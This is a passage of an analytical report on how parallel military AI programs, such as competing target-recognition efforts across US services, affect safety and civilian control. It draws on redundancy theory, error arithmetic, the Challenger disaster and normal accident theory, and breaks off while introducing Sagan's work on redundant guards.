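# Competing Parallel Military AI Programs: Effects on Safety and Civilian Control

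## Parallel military AI programs and what is being asked about them

Armed forces seldom build artificial intelligence in one place. An army, a navy and an air force each have their own budgets, laboratories and suppliers of AI models or AI-enabled systems. Once software is good enough for a military task, such as finding vehicles in drone video, several of them are likely to start work on it. Parallel programs are two or more separately managed efforts to build systems for the same or closely similar tasks. In the United States alone, the president's budget request for fiscal year 2027 includes $58.5 billion of AI-related military investment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026).

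Informed people disagree about whether this division makes military AI safer and whether it increases or reduces elected leaders' control over it. Some of them start from engineering, where redundancy is valued. Redundancy means having more parts or organizations than the task strictly needs, so that one can make up for or check another. Airliners have more than one engine for this reason, and on this view having two target-recognition programs offers similar protection.

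Others start from how organizations behave. Two teams that train on the same data or buy the same commercial model may make the same mistake at the same time. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when supposedly separate units fail from one shared cause. People also check less carefully when they believe somebody else is checking too, which is called social shirking. And a congressional committee that oversees dozens of programs may not watch any of them closely.

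Scholars of civil-military relations similarly disagree about whether rivalry between armed services helps civilians control them. A rival service can give civilians a second opinion on what the first one tells them, and rulers who fear coups have often kept several armed organizations so that none can seize power alone, a practice known as counterbalancing. But rivals also hide information from each other and from their superiors, and civilians have to supervise each additional organization.

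Some of this dispute is about facts and can be settled with evidence, but much of it comes from ambiguous terms. People use "parallel programs" for arrangements that work quite differently once the systems are in use. They also use "safe" to mean protected against different kinds of failure, and preventing one kind can make another more likely.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, defines three terms for divided work across the government in its evaluation guide *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one organization inside an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and the service could be delivered better. Overlap means that several programs have similar goals, do similar things to reach them, or target similar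 beneficiaries. Duplication, the narrowest term, means that two or more programs do the same things or provide the same services to the same beneficiaries.

Suppose two services each build a target-recognition system, software that picks out objects in a sensor feed and labels them as, say, an enemy tank or a civilian truck. Because both services work on battlefield AI, their efforts are fragmented if better coordination would bring some benefit. If the Army's system looks for tanks in video from small drones and the Air Force's looks for tanks in images from high-flying aircraft, the two overlap. If both label the same vehicles in the same feeds for the same commander, they duplicate each other.

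Real programs mostly seem to overlap. The trade outlet DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Army office in charge of ammunition asked industry for automatic target recognition to help soldiers spot threats during autonomous breaching, the clearing of a path through obstacles. A different Army center has connected target recognition to small drones for infantry squads, as described in the U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, have a version for underwater drones. They cut the time for updating its models from six months to a few days, according to Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs*. The Air Force has its own plans for AI target tracking, which Army Recognition suggested the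 other services might one day adopt. All of these efforts search sensor data for things of military interest, but in different places and for different users.

None of GAO's terms implies that an arrangement is good or bad. Its auditors found both good and bad effects when they examined the eight federal agencies that oversee the safety of consumer products. Two of those agencies regulate certain infant carriers that parents can also use in cars, and agencies told the auditors that combining expertise makes oversight more complete. For some recreational boating equipment, however, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible. GAO noted that without a more formal way of settling roles, some potentially unsafe products might escape regulation.

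### Four arrangements that share a name

GAO's terms describe how similar two programs are, but how the finished systems connect matters at least as much for safety. Suppose the Army and the Air Force each have a working target-recognition system, and an Army brigade is flying a drone over a road.

The Air Force system might be a backup that takes over the brigade's video feed if the Army system crashes. For that to work, it must be able to read the Army drone's video, its developers must have trained it on the vehicles and terrain the brigade faces, and it must already be cleared for the Army's network. Something must also detect that the Army system has failed. A crash is easy to detect, but a program can mislabel a camouflaged tank as a bush while running normally, and a backup that waits for a crash would not switch on in that case.

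Alternatively, the Air Force system might serve as a cross-check, where either both systems must agree before anything happens or a disagreement raises an alarm. Both would process the same frames at the same time, and a vehicle would go on the target list only if both labeled it as enemy. They would need a shared set of labels, because somebody has to decide whether "tank" and "tracked vehicle" count as agreement. They would also need a rule for handling disagreement and a person with the time and authority to apply it. Software engineers use a deliberate form of this called N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on the output.

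With rival prototypes, by contrast, each service builds a system, an evaluator puts both through the same trial, and the Department keeps the better one. This requires a common test and an official who can cut off either service's funding. It may well produce a good system, because the better of two attempts will usually beat a single attempt. But after the choice, only one system monitors the road, so if it mislabels a school bus, there is no second system that might catch the error. The Department could keep the losing system updated and connected as a backup, but someone would have to keep paying for it.

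Finally, the two programs may have no link. The Army's system monitors Army feeds and the Air Force's monitors Air Force feeds. This arrangement requires no coordination, which is probably one reason it is common. It offers some protection, because a bad software update in one service does not affect the other's system, whereas a single shared system could fail everywhere at once. But it does not protect the people on the road below the brigade's drone, because the Air Force system, however good, does not monitor that drone's feed.

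Only the backup and the cross-check provide redundancy in operation, where a second system has a job to do when the first goes wrong. Rival prototypes provide redundancy during development, until the military chooses between them. Unlinked programs limit how far a fault spreads but do not catch it. The number of programs a military runs is therefore a poor measure of its protection, and having two does not by itself mean that one will catch the other's mistakes.

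### Two kinds of failure, and civilian control

A failure to act occurs when a system does not do what it should, as when a weapon does not fire on a valid order or the brigade's software misses a real tank. A wrongful action is something the system should not have done, such as attacking the wrong target. Reliability here mostly concerns failures to act, and safety mostly concerns wrongful actions. Adding systems affects the two differently, as an example with invented numbers illustrates.

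In a hypothetical example, two target-recognition systems each miss 10 percent of enemy vehicles and wrongly mark 2 percent of civilian vehicles as enemy. Their failures are independent, meaning that one system's failure on a vehicle makes the other's no more or less likely.

| Rule for marking a vehicle as enemy | Enemy vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|
| One system alone | 10% | 2% |
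| Either system's mark is enough | 1% | 3.96% |
| Both systems must mark it | 19% | 0.04% |

If a mark from either system is enough, an enemy vehicle goes unmarked only when both systems miss it (0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01). But a civilian vehicle stays off the list only when both get it right (0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604), so wrongful marks nearly double. Here the second system acts as a backup that rechecks every vehicle the first one passed over. A backup that switches on only after a crash would add fewer wrongful marks but also catch fewer missed enemy vehicles. If both systems must agree, one civilian vehicle in 2,500 is wrongly marked, and almost a fifth of enemy vehicles go unmarked.

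The better rule depends on which kind of error the brigade fears more and on whether the two systems err independently. If both systems always erred on the same vehicles, the figures would stay at 10 percent and 2 percent under every rule, so the second system would add cost but no benefit.

Civilian control, which is distinct from safety and reliability, is the ability of elected leaders and their appointees to set military policy, know what the forces do and have their decisions carried out. A system can be safe and reliable but still weaken civilian control if nobody outside the service that owns it knows how it works. A cross-check that prevents wrongful attacks can also delay a strike that the president has lawfully ordered, which reduces both control and reliability.

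Suppose the secretary of defense merges the two target-recognition programs and keeps the Army's software. Policy becomes easier to set, because there is one director to question and one set of rules to change, and a single order to stop marking vehicles near hospitals applies everywhere. But it may become harder to know what the forces do, because nobody outside the remaining program has both the data and the motive to point out that its software performs badly at dusk. Any fault in that software also reaches both services. The merger could therefore improve one part of civilian control, weaken another and make a widespread failure more likely. Claims that parallel programs are safer or easier to control need to specify the arrangement and the type of failure.

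### Who builds military AI in the United States

The US Department of Defense, which has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since 2025, consists of separately managed components, such as the military services and the defense agencies. By February 2026 the Department had counted 378 AI use cases, meaning specific scenarios in which it employs AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit of October 2026. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reported that officials thought the real total was probably higher. This count does not show how many of the use cases do the same job as another, so it is better evidence of the scale of military AI use than of parallel programs.

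The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO, used for both the official and the office) has primary responsibility for AI policy across the Department, but it does not run most of the programs. The deputy secretary of defense created the post in December 2021, and the office absorbed the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Defense Digital Service and parts of the chief data officer's organization. Officials described the approach to responsible AI as "federated," meaning that the CDAO issues guidance and the components carry it out with their own people and money.

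The CDAO used to report directly to the deputy secretary. According to GAO, the Department had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering starting in August 2025, which put it one level further from the top. In November 2026 it was renamed the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Most of the laws and audits that concern it still use the old name.

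The Department has not fully defined in writing its components' responsibilities to its central leadership and to one another. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the Department issue guidance defining the roles of the services and other organizations that collaborate on AI. The Department agreed, but in August 2026 officials were still coordinating the documents and expected to finish by April 2027.

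The current plan for all this activity dates from January 9, 2026, when the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy as a memorandum from Secretary Pete Hegseth. Seven "pace-setting projects" form its core:

- Swarm Forge is a competition to find and test new ways of fighting with, and against, AI-enabled systems.
- Agent Network develops AI agents for battle management, from campaign planning to the execution of strikes.
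- Ender's Foundry works on AI-enabled simulation.
- Open Arsenal aims to turn technical intelligence into weapons within hours.
- Project Grant applies AI to deterrence.
- GenAI.mil gives the Department's three million staff access to commercial AI models.
- Enterprise Agents builds AI agents for office work.

Each of the seven projects has one accountable leader and a sponsoring organization, and reports progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The seven do different jobs, so they are hardly parallel to one another. But Hegseth also told every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity to name at least three projects of its own that would "fast-follow" the seven, which adds up to dozens of parallel efforts modeled on the same few originals. The CDAO tracks these efforts and ranks them by speed and impact.

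A heading in the memorandum reads "Competition > Centralized Planning". Under it Hegseth called for small teams to compete, with decisions about future money, and about which systems to retire, resting mainly on measures of usage and mission impact. In the terms used above this is closest to rival prototypes. It differs from a weapons trial in one way that matters for safety, because usage shows how much people like a system and does not show how often it is wrong. If brigades prefer the Army's target-recognition software because it is faster, it may win the money even though the Air Force's marks fewer civilian trucks. Measures of mission impact might correct for this, depending on what the CDAO puts into them. (The same memorandum set up a board that can waive testing and approval requirements that are not in statute.)

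So far, it is hard to judge how well the competition works. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) pointed out in August that the Department had missed its July 2026 deadline for first demonstrations and had not said publicly where the projects stood. By then, the Department had also increased the number of suppliers of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

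Maven, by contrast, is a move toward a single system. The Department began Project Maven in 2017 to detect and identify objects in imagery and video. The Maven Smart System, built by the company Palantir, combines such detections with tools for target management and planning. By March 2026, all the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct operations, were using it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

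Maven's management has been less unified than its use. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, traces the changes. Project Maven began under the under secretary for intelligence. In 2022 the Department split the work between the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produced the computer-vision models, and the CDAO, which paid for the licenses and ran the text-based functions. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered oversight of the platform to move entirely to the CDAO. Even then, DefenseScoop (2026) reported, Feinberg gave the under secretary for research and engineering the job of authorizing the system and sent its contracts through an existing Army agreement.

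Maven matters to parallel programs because separate efforts can feed into it. If the Army's and the Air Force's target-recognition systems both delivered their results through Maven, a fault there would affect both, even if the two teams had worked separately. Maven also matters for civilian control. In November 2026 Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who was directing the program, and the renamed CDAO's website listed only the office's head and principal deputy, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Pentagon officials presumably know who runs Maven, but Congress and the public need this basic information too.

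Below the center, each service builds AI in its own way. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a comparison by a Navy engineering officer, found the Navy perhaps the most mature, with a government-owned software factory for its ships and a task force that tries out commercial drone boats. Nearly all of the Navy's AI work is for war at sea, and it has no built-in way to hand that work to another service. The Air Force has the most structured guidebook for buying AI, but it is informal and program offices follow it unevenly. The Army organizes its buying around platforms, so the office responsible for a ground vehicle also manages that vehicle's AI targeting aid. As a result, two Army offices can build similar aids that do not work together.

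The Army has since begun to consolidate. In an October 2026 release carried by Soldier Systems (2026), it announced a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command that brings together five organizations, and referred to a new acquisition executive for autonomy. This may reduce duplication within the Army, but it does not change the divisions between the services.

Those divisions are clearest in testing. Each service's test authority decides how much evidence is enough, and Courtney found that one service's certification carries no presumptive weight with another. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts faults in aircraft engines and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy would run its own evaluation from the beginning, with no obligation to read the Air Force's case. Some of this is proper because ships and aircraft differ. But permission to run software on a service's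 network routinely takes three to six months or longer, and an Army approval for office networks does not extend to devices in the field. If the Army's target-recognition system fails, the brigade with the drone cannot switch to the Air Force's, even if the Air Force has a good one, unless someone has already tested it on the Army's data and cleared it for the Army's field network.

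## The case that duplication makes systems more reliable

The political scientist Martin Landau opened his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* with an emergency landing. The pilot of his airliner had compensated for a rudder problem by using other features of the aircraft, which would have been impossible if the plane had only one way to steer. Landau thought public administration could learn from this, because reformers generally wanted one office for each task and regarded overlap as waste.

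The Pentagon had recently adopted a version of the reformers' ideal. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara's planning and budgeting system compared weapons projects so that officials could find duplicates, such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, and choose one. *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a post on the procurement blog Acquisition Talk, contrasts Landau's article with that system. One reader objected in the comments that McNamara's analysts had also backed the nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, which is among the most expensive forms of redundancy. The objection seems fair. Few people oppose redundancy everywhere, and most of the dispute is about where it is worthwhile.

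Landau's main concern was error. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* quotes his argument that an organization with the absolute minimum of parts could not detect its own mistakes. Engineers hold much the same view of machines. According to a textbook chapter by Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), the first step toward a reliable system is to detect errors, which requires extra information to check a result against. If a target-recognition program labels a school bus as an armored vehicle, nothing in its output reveals the mistake. If a second program labels the same object as a bus, the brigade knows that one of them is wrong, although it still has to find out which.

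Landau concluded that an agency that does not yet know what works should run several competing strategies at once, because any new policy is an experiment. The strategies should be kept separate so that the agency can tell which one produced the result. He described the savings that managers may expect from committing early to a single plan as a false economy, and the control they may expect as a ritual. Acquisition Talk offers rocket launches as an example. The Department was paying one supplier an average of more than $400 million per launch, and it could not know that this was too much until SpaceX showed that a launch could cost less than $100 million.

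Landau also took from the mathematician John von Neumann the result that a reliable system can be built from unreliable parts. A process with 100 steps, each of which works 99 percent of the time, succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time if every step has to work. If every step has a backup that fails independently, each pair fails once in 10,000 times and the whole process succeeds about 99 percent of the time. Landau's version was that arithmetic increases in redundancy yield geometric increases in reliability. Perfecting the parts may well be more expensive than adding backups, as *On the Construction of Minimally Redundant Reliable System Designs* (1961) noted of digital equipment.

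### Buses, trains and a closed bridge

An argument based on airliners and circuits might not apply to public agencies, which have budgets to defend and staff who go on strike. Jonathan Bendor, who made the general case in *Parallel Systems: Redundancy in Government* (1985), tested it on urban transit in *Redundancy in Public Transit* (1980), which compared three American regions.

In the San Francisco Bay Area, a bus agency and a rapid rail district served overlapping routes. The buses had two long strikes, and the trains had mechanical trouble and labor disputes. Because the two organizations were almost completely independent, a breakdown in one did not impair the other, and the combined system proved more reliable than either part. When the Loma Prieta earthquake closed the Bay Bridge in 1989, commuters switched to other bridges and to the rail tube under the bay, which had huge and underused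 capacity, according to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*. A month earlier, an auditor might have considered that spare capacity wasteful.

Washington, D.C., had a single agency for both buses and trains. Bendor expected it to do worse, but it was more reliable than he had predicted, largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative technical design. However, the merger led managers to give the old and ailing bus system too little support and attention. A monopoly can therefore be reliable if it sticks to proven technology, but that is hard to do in military AI, where the technology changes every few months.

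These case studies cover only a few cities and measure whether a service kept running, so they are evidence about what this report calls failures to act. The Bay Area's experience does not show whether two overlapping agencies would commit fewer wrongful actions than one.

In Bendor's remaining case, Minneapolis–St. Paul, several organizations competed to plan transit for the same region, and he expected the rivalry to make them search harder for alternatives. An economist had already worked out the same argument for rival prototypes of fighter aircraft.

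### Parallel development when nobody knows the answer

Richard Nelson studied Air Force research at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reconstructs a numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article on parallel research. In the example, the Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs on paper. Building and flying a prototype of one design costs $10 million and takes 20 months, after which the Air Force knows whether the design is good or poor. Each design has a 0.4 probability of being good. A good design needs another $50 million and 20 months to finish, while a poor one needs another $100 million and 50 months.

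With one prototype, the expected cost is $90 million (10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100). A second prototype adds $10 million but cuts the chance of having only poor designs from 60 percent to 36 percent. Because a good design costs $50 million less to finish than a poor one, the second prototype saves an average of $12 million in finishing costs. Building two prototypes is therefore $2 million cheaper on average than building one, as well as faster.

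| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months |

Scherer added the last row. Nelson had compared parallel prototypes only with a single prototype, but the Air Force could also build one, drop it if it turned out poor, and start another. That strategy is the cheapest and slowest in the table. If each month of delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumed, building three prototypes at once is best. If a month costs less than about $500,000, trying designs one after another is better than trying two at once. The case for parallel work therefore depends heavily on how much delay costs.

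Nelson's earlier RAND memorandum, *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), set out when the Air Force should use parallel development. It makes most sense when the technical advance is large, when the best alternative is considerably uncertain, and when prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. Military AI probably meets the first two conditions for many tasks. The third is less clear, because a trial model may be cheap to build, but a convincing test needs labeled data, test ranges and experts.

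The example also depends on the flight test revealing whether a design is good. If the test measured only how much pilots enjoyed the aircraft, a second prototype would help much less. The Department's January 2026 strategy runs some risk of the same problem because it relies heavily on usage to decide which AI projects get money.

### The arithmetic of backups and agreement

Once the systems are in service, their reliability depends on how they are connected. In a passage that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, Bendor illustrated the simplest arrangement with a car that has two brake circuits. If each circuit fails one time in ten and neither affects the other, both fail together one time in a hundred. Drivers seldom worry about brakes that engage on their own, so the example considers only brakes that fail to work. Weapons can also fail by firing without an order.

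Suppose a unit fails to act when it should with probability *f* = 0.1 and acts when it should not with probability *w* = 0.01. As with the two target-recognition systems on the brigade's road, pairing units makes one error less likely and the other more likely. If either unit can act alone, the probability that both fail to act falls to *f*² = 0.01, but the probability that at least one acts wrongly rises to 1 − (1 − *w*)² = 0.0199. If both must agree, the probability of wrongful action falls to *w*² = 0.0001, but the probability of failure to act rises to 1 − (1 − *f*)² = 0.19.

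Landau's arithmetic thus holds for only one kind of error at a time. In this example, each added backup divides the probability of a failure to act by ten but raises the probability of wrongful action by almost 0.01. Requiring more units to agree makes wrongful action less likely and failure to act more likely.

Majority voting avoids the trade-off by making both failure to act and wrongful action less likely than with a single unit. When two of three units must agree, the group fails to act if exactly two units fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The probability of this is 3*f*²(1 − *f*) + *f*³ = 0.028. The same formula with *w* gives about 0.0003 for wrongful action. Using five units lowers both probabilities further.

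| Rule for acting | Failure to act | Wrongful action |
|---|---|---|
| One unit alone | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Either of two | 0.01 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two | 0.19 | 0.0001 |
| Two of three | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| Three of five | 0.0086 | 0.00001 |

A two-out-of-three voting system is less reliable than a single component in the long run, according to lecture slides from the University of Illinois. This is because a majority vote helps only while each unit is right more than half the time, and hardware drops below that level as it wears out. Target-recognition software does not wear out, but its accuracy can also fall below that level if an enemy repaints its tanks. If each of three programs then recognizes a tank only 40 percent of the time, the majority recognizes it about 35 percent of the time, and a brigade would do better with one program. The component that counts the votes can also fail.

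All of these figures assume that the units fail independently. If a shared cause stops every unit on one occasion in a hundred, no number of backups can bring the probability of failing to act below 0.01. Shared causes can stop even well-made machines. In 1982, a cloud of volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747, an incident relevant to the limits of redundancy calculations discussed in *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009). Only experiments can show how far separately built AI systems share their failures.

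### Challenger and the choice of error

The space shuttle Challenger was lost with all seven astronauts 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, as The Scientist's *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk* recounts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket designed by the company Morton Thiokol. The rubber O-rings that sealed the joint had stiffened in the cold that morning.

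Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's work to NASA. Landau had concentrated on keeping a service running, but NASA could make two kinds of mistake, launching an unsafe shuttle or holding back a sound one. If any one of several offices can authorize a launch, they act as backups for one another, and the agency will rarely hold back a sound shuttle but will fly more unsafe missions. If every office must approve, it will fly fewer unsafe missions but postpone more sound ones. Adding offices that could each authorize a launch alone would have made the accident more likely, so an agency has to decide which mistake it most wants to avoid before it adds offices.

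NASA required approval at several levels before launching Challenger. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol advised against flying in such cold. Their managers overruled them, and the NASA officials who had heard the objection did not pass it on to the people with the final say. The later approvals therefore added little protection, because the people giving them did not know about the objection. The backup O-ring in the booster joint also added little protection, because the cold affected both O-rings.

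Systems that require many approvals also come under pressure to relax them. Suppose four offices each wrongly hold back a sound shuttle 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they will delay about 19 percent of sound launches. Managers, politicians and journalists see each of those delays, but they don't see the disasters that the reviews prevented. A commander whose two AI systems keep disagreeing about tanks that turn out to be real might likewise start ignoring the second system.

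For weapons, the figures above allow a rough calculation of whether to use a second system as a backup or require both systems to agree before acting. Compared with one system alone, a backup lowers failures to act by 0.09 and raises wrongful actions by 0.0099. Requiring agreement has the opposite effects, by the same amounts. If occasions that call for action are as common as those that don't, requiring agreement is better when a wrongful action is more than about nine times as bad as a failure to act. Otherwise, a backup is better.

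But the occasions are rarely equally common. On a road where civilian vehicles outnumber enemy ones by ten to one, there are ten times as many chances to act wrongly, and the threshold falls to about 0.9. A commander there should require agreement even if striking a civilian truck were only as bad as missing a tank, and most people would consider it much worse. Backups probably make more sense for a gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles in the open ocean, where civilian objects are rare and a single failure to fire may sink the ship, though a navy could reasonably want both structures on the same vessel.

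### Overlapping checks on an aircraft carrier

Some organizations seem to manage both errors at once. In the 1980s, Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, which came to be called high-reliability organizations. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes their best-known example, the flight deck of a US Navy aircraft carrier, where young crews with high turnover launch and recover jets in a very small space.

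Much of the redundancy they found there came from people. A landing jet catches a cable, and the crew must set the cable's tension for that aircraft's type and weight. A wrong setting can wreck the jet or send it off the deck, so people at several stations repeat and confirm the setting over more than one channel while others listen in. Even the most junior sailor on deck may stop a landing without asking a superior if they see something wrong.

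A landing on an aircraft carrier goes ahead only if nobody objects, and this cross-check keeps wrongful actions rare. Requiring agreement would normally also cause many false alarms, but a false alarm on a carrier does little harm because the pilot can usually fly around and try again. A drone that can circle for another ten minutes while a second program examines the image has the same advantage, but a missile in its final seconds has no time to wait.

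The carrier studies are weaker evidence for parallel programs than for cross-checks inside a single program. A carrier's deck crew serves under one captain, trains together daily and watches the same aircraft. Two services building target-recognition software in different states share none of these conditions. The studies also covered organizations chosen from those that already had good records, so they could not separate the effect of overlapping checks on safety from that of training or discipline. Scott Sagan and Charles Perrow, the best-known critics of this school, doubt that such checks work as well as its members believe.

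### What a second system has to be worth

An old objection to duplication is that it costs money. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wrote in 2005 that "a person performing a redundant task is not contributing to our defense," while the military historian Frederick Kagan called redundancy inherently a virtue in war. Blanken and Lepore (2012), in *Unpacking the various meanings of redundancy*, quote both and argue that neither can be right in general, partly because "redundancy" has several meanings. Sixteen identical armored divisions are extra capacity, since a commander can use them all. Several radio links carrying the same message are redundant in the stricter sense, because only one has to get through.

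They give a simple rule for that stricter kind. Suppose a mission is worth *V*, each unit costs *C* to field, and each succeeds independently with probability *p*. A second unit matters only when the first fails and the second succeeds, so it is worth fielding if *p*(1 − *p*)*V* is greater than *C*. If the mission is worth $10 million, each unit costs $500,000 and the success rate is 90 percent, a second unit adds $900,000 of expected value and is worth buying. A third would add only $90,000, which is less than it costs.

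A second unit is worth more if it fails under different conditions from the first. In Blanken and Lepore's example of destroying enemy armor, winter weather may ground aircraft while tanks keep fighting, and spring mud may stop the tanks just as the aircraft return. If one unit always worked when the other failed, the second unit in the example would be worth $1 million instead of $900,000. If both always failed together, it would be worth nothing. So when each unit is already fairly reliable, a buyer gains little by looking for systems with opposite weaknesses but loses a lot by accidentally buying two with the same weakness.

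The rule also leaves out wrongful action. To include it, a planner would have to subtract the expected harm from the second unit's own mistakes. For weapons, that harm may be much larger than the purchase price, so even a free target-recognition program can do more harm than good.

A second organization can be useful even if nobody needs its output. Blanken and Lepore argue that when civilians cannot judge how hard a technical task is, they can give it to two agencies and reward the one that does better, because ranking two results takes less expertise than evaluating one. Duplication can also protect an organization against other organizations' broken promises. The Marine Corps keeps roughly 20 squadrons of its own attack aircraft because Marines came to believe during the Second World War and the Korean War that the other services would not make supporting them a priority. An Army brigade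 that depended on the Air Force for updates to its AI might have similar worries.

They do not defend all duplication. They judged the Marine Corps's special operations command, announced in 2005, to be mostly waste, since the military could have expanded existing units for much less. Agencies seek to grow, and contractors and members of Congress protect programs that bring them money. The law professor Michael Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* (2011) similarly traces many duplicate federal programs to congressional committees with overlapping jurisdictions, each wanting its own program. Unplanned duplicates may also add less reliability than planned ones, because nobody has designed them to fail separately and they may share suppliers and blind spots.

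*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* presents a model in which some duplicate research is worthwhile under uncertainty, but competing firms may still do too much of it. Military services that each start an AI project without regard to the others could easily do the same.

The usual reply is that consolidating early costs money too, though less visibly. In 1942 American officials were backing five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million. Scherer describes how the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. In December 1941 the centrifuge was one of the two favorites, but by November 1942 officials had canceled its production plant as unworkable. If they had funded only one method to save $400 million, they might well have chosen the centrifuge. (Centrifuges did work eventually, and later became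 the preferred method of poorer countries.) The bomb was an extreme case, with an enormous perceived value and a deadline set by a war, but Scherer's calculations suggest more generally that the larger the benefit and the less likely any single approach is to succeed, the more approaches are worth funding.

One way to limit the cost is to duplicate only the early, cheap stages. Doran would encourage redundancy in designing programs but discourage it in implementing them, and Nelson also recommended parallel projects mainly at the start. But in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson allowed that for the most uncertain cases it might be good strategy to develop several systems completely and test them before choosing one for production.

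Landau's argument is a reason against making that final choice. Once the Department has picked a winner and closed the other programs, it again has an organization with the minimum number of parts and no second answer to compare with the first. Blanken and Lepore acknowledge that where performance stays hard to measure, a government may have to keep at least two agencies active just to evaluate either. The performance of AI models in service will probably stay hard to measure, since developers keep updating them and opponents keep adapting. If so, a second target-recognition program would have to keep receiving money, data and tests for years after it had lost the competition.

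## The case that duplication makes dangerous systems less safe

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after safety devices contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however careful their operators are, and that adding safety devices may not help.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) describes the Three Mile Island accident. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened automatically, as designed, but then stuck open, and a third of the core's water escaped. The operators did not know the valve was open because its indicator light had also failed. An emergency cooling system started, but one of its valves was wrongly closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator showing this. All this took 13 seconds. The control room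 had some 2,000 alarms, and the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

Perrow blamed two properties of the plant. It was complex, meaning parts with no obvious relation could affect one another. It was also tightly coupled, meaning one failure led to the next before anyone could work out what was happening and step in. A university is complex too, but if two departments' plans conflict, they usually have weeks to sort it out.

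Extra safety parts can make a system more complex. A machine with ten parts has 45 pairs of parts that might affect each other, and adding two backups raises that to 66. Most of these pairs will never matter, but the designers have to work out which ones will. Backups can also hide faults. If a brigade's second target-recognition program picks up the tanks that the first one misses, the Army may not notice for months that the first has stopped working, and will be depending on one program while believing it has two.

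The claim that accidents are inevitable in the long run is hard to test, because a plant that has run safely for thirty years may not have run long enough to have one. The more modest claim that safety devices can cause accidents of their own is easier to defend. A designer who counts only the accidents these devices prevent will overrate them.

### The bomber at Thule

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, tested Perrow's theory on the US nuclear forces of the Cold War. This was a hard test for the theory because these forces had money, discipline and many overlapping checks, and few organizations have had stronger reasons to avoid accidents. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) nevertheless describes a series of close calls, including some caused by safeguards.

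One of them happened at Thule in Greenland, where the United States had a radar station to warn of Soviet missiles. If headquarters lost contact with the station, it might mean an attack or just a broken communications line, so the Air Force kept a B-52 bomber flying nearby whose crew could look and report. On January 21, 1968, one of these bombers caught fire while carrying four hydrogen bombs and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion.

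The Air Force had added the bomber to prevent a false alarm, but if it had hit the radar station, the crash could have caused a very convincing one. Headquarters would have lost contact with the station and the bomber at the same moment, which is what a Soviet attack would have looked like.

None of the incidents Sagan studied led to an accidental nuclear explosion or war, so a defender of redundancy could say that the checks worked. Political leaders had demanded that nuclear weapons always work when ordered and never go off otherwise. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes his conclusion that the military had done worse at this than people knew, but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. The record alone doesn't show how much of that success came from redundancy and how much from luck.

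### Three ways for extra guards to backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, gave three reasons why this could make the facilities less secure. The paper drew several replies, and Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, turned Sagan's argument into a computer simulation.

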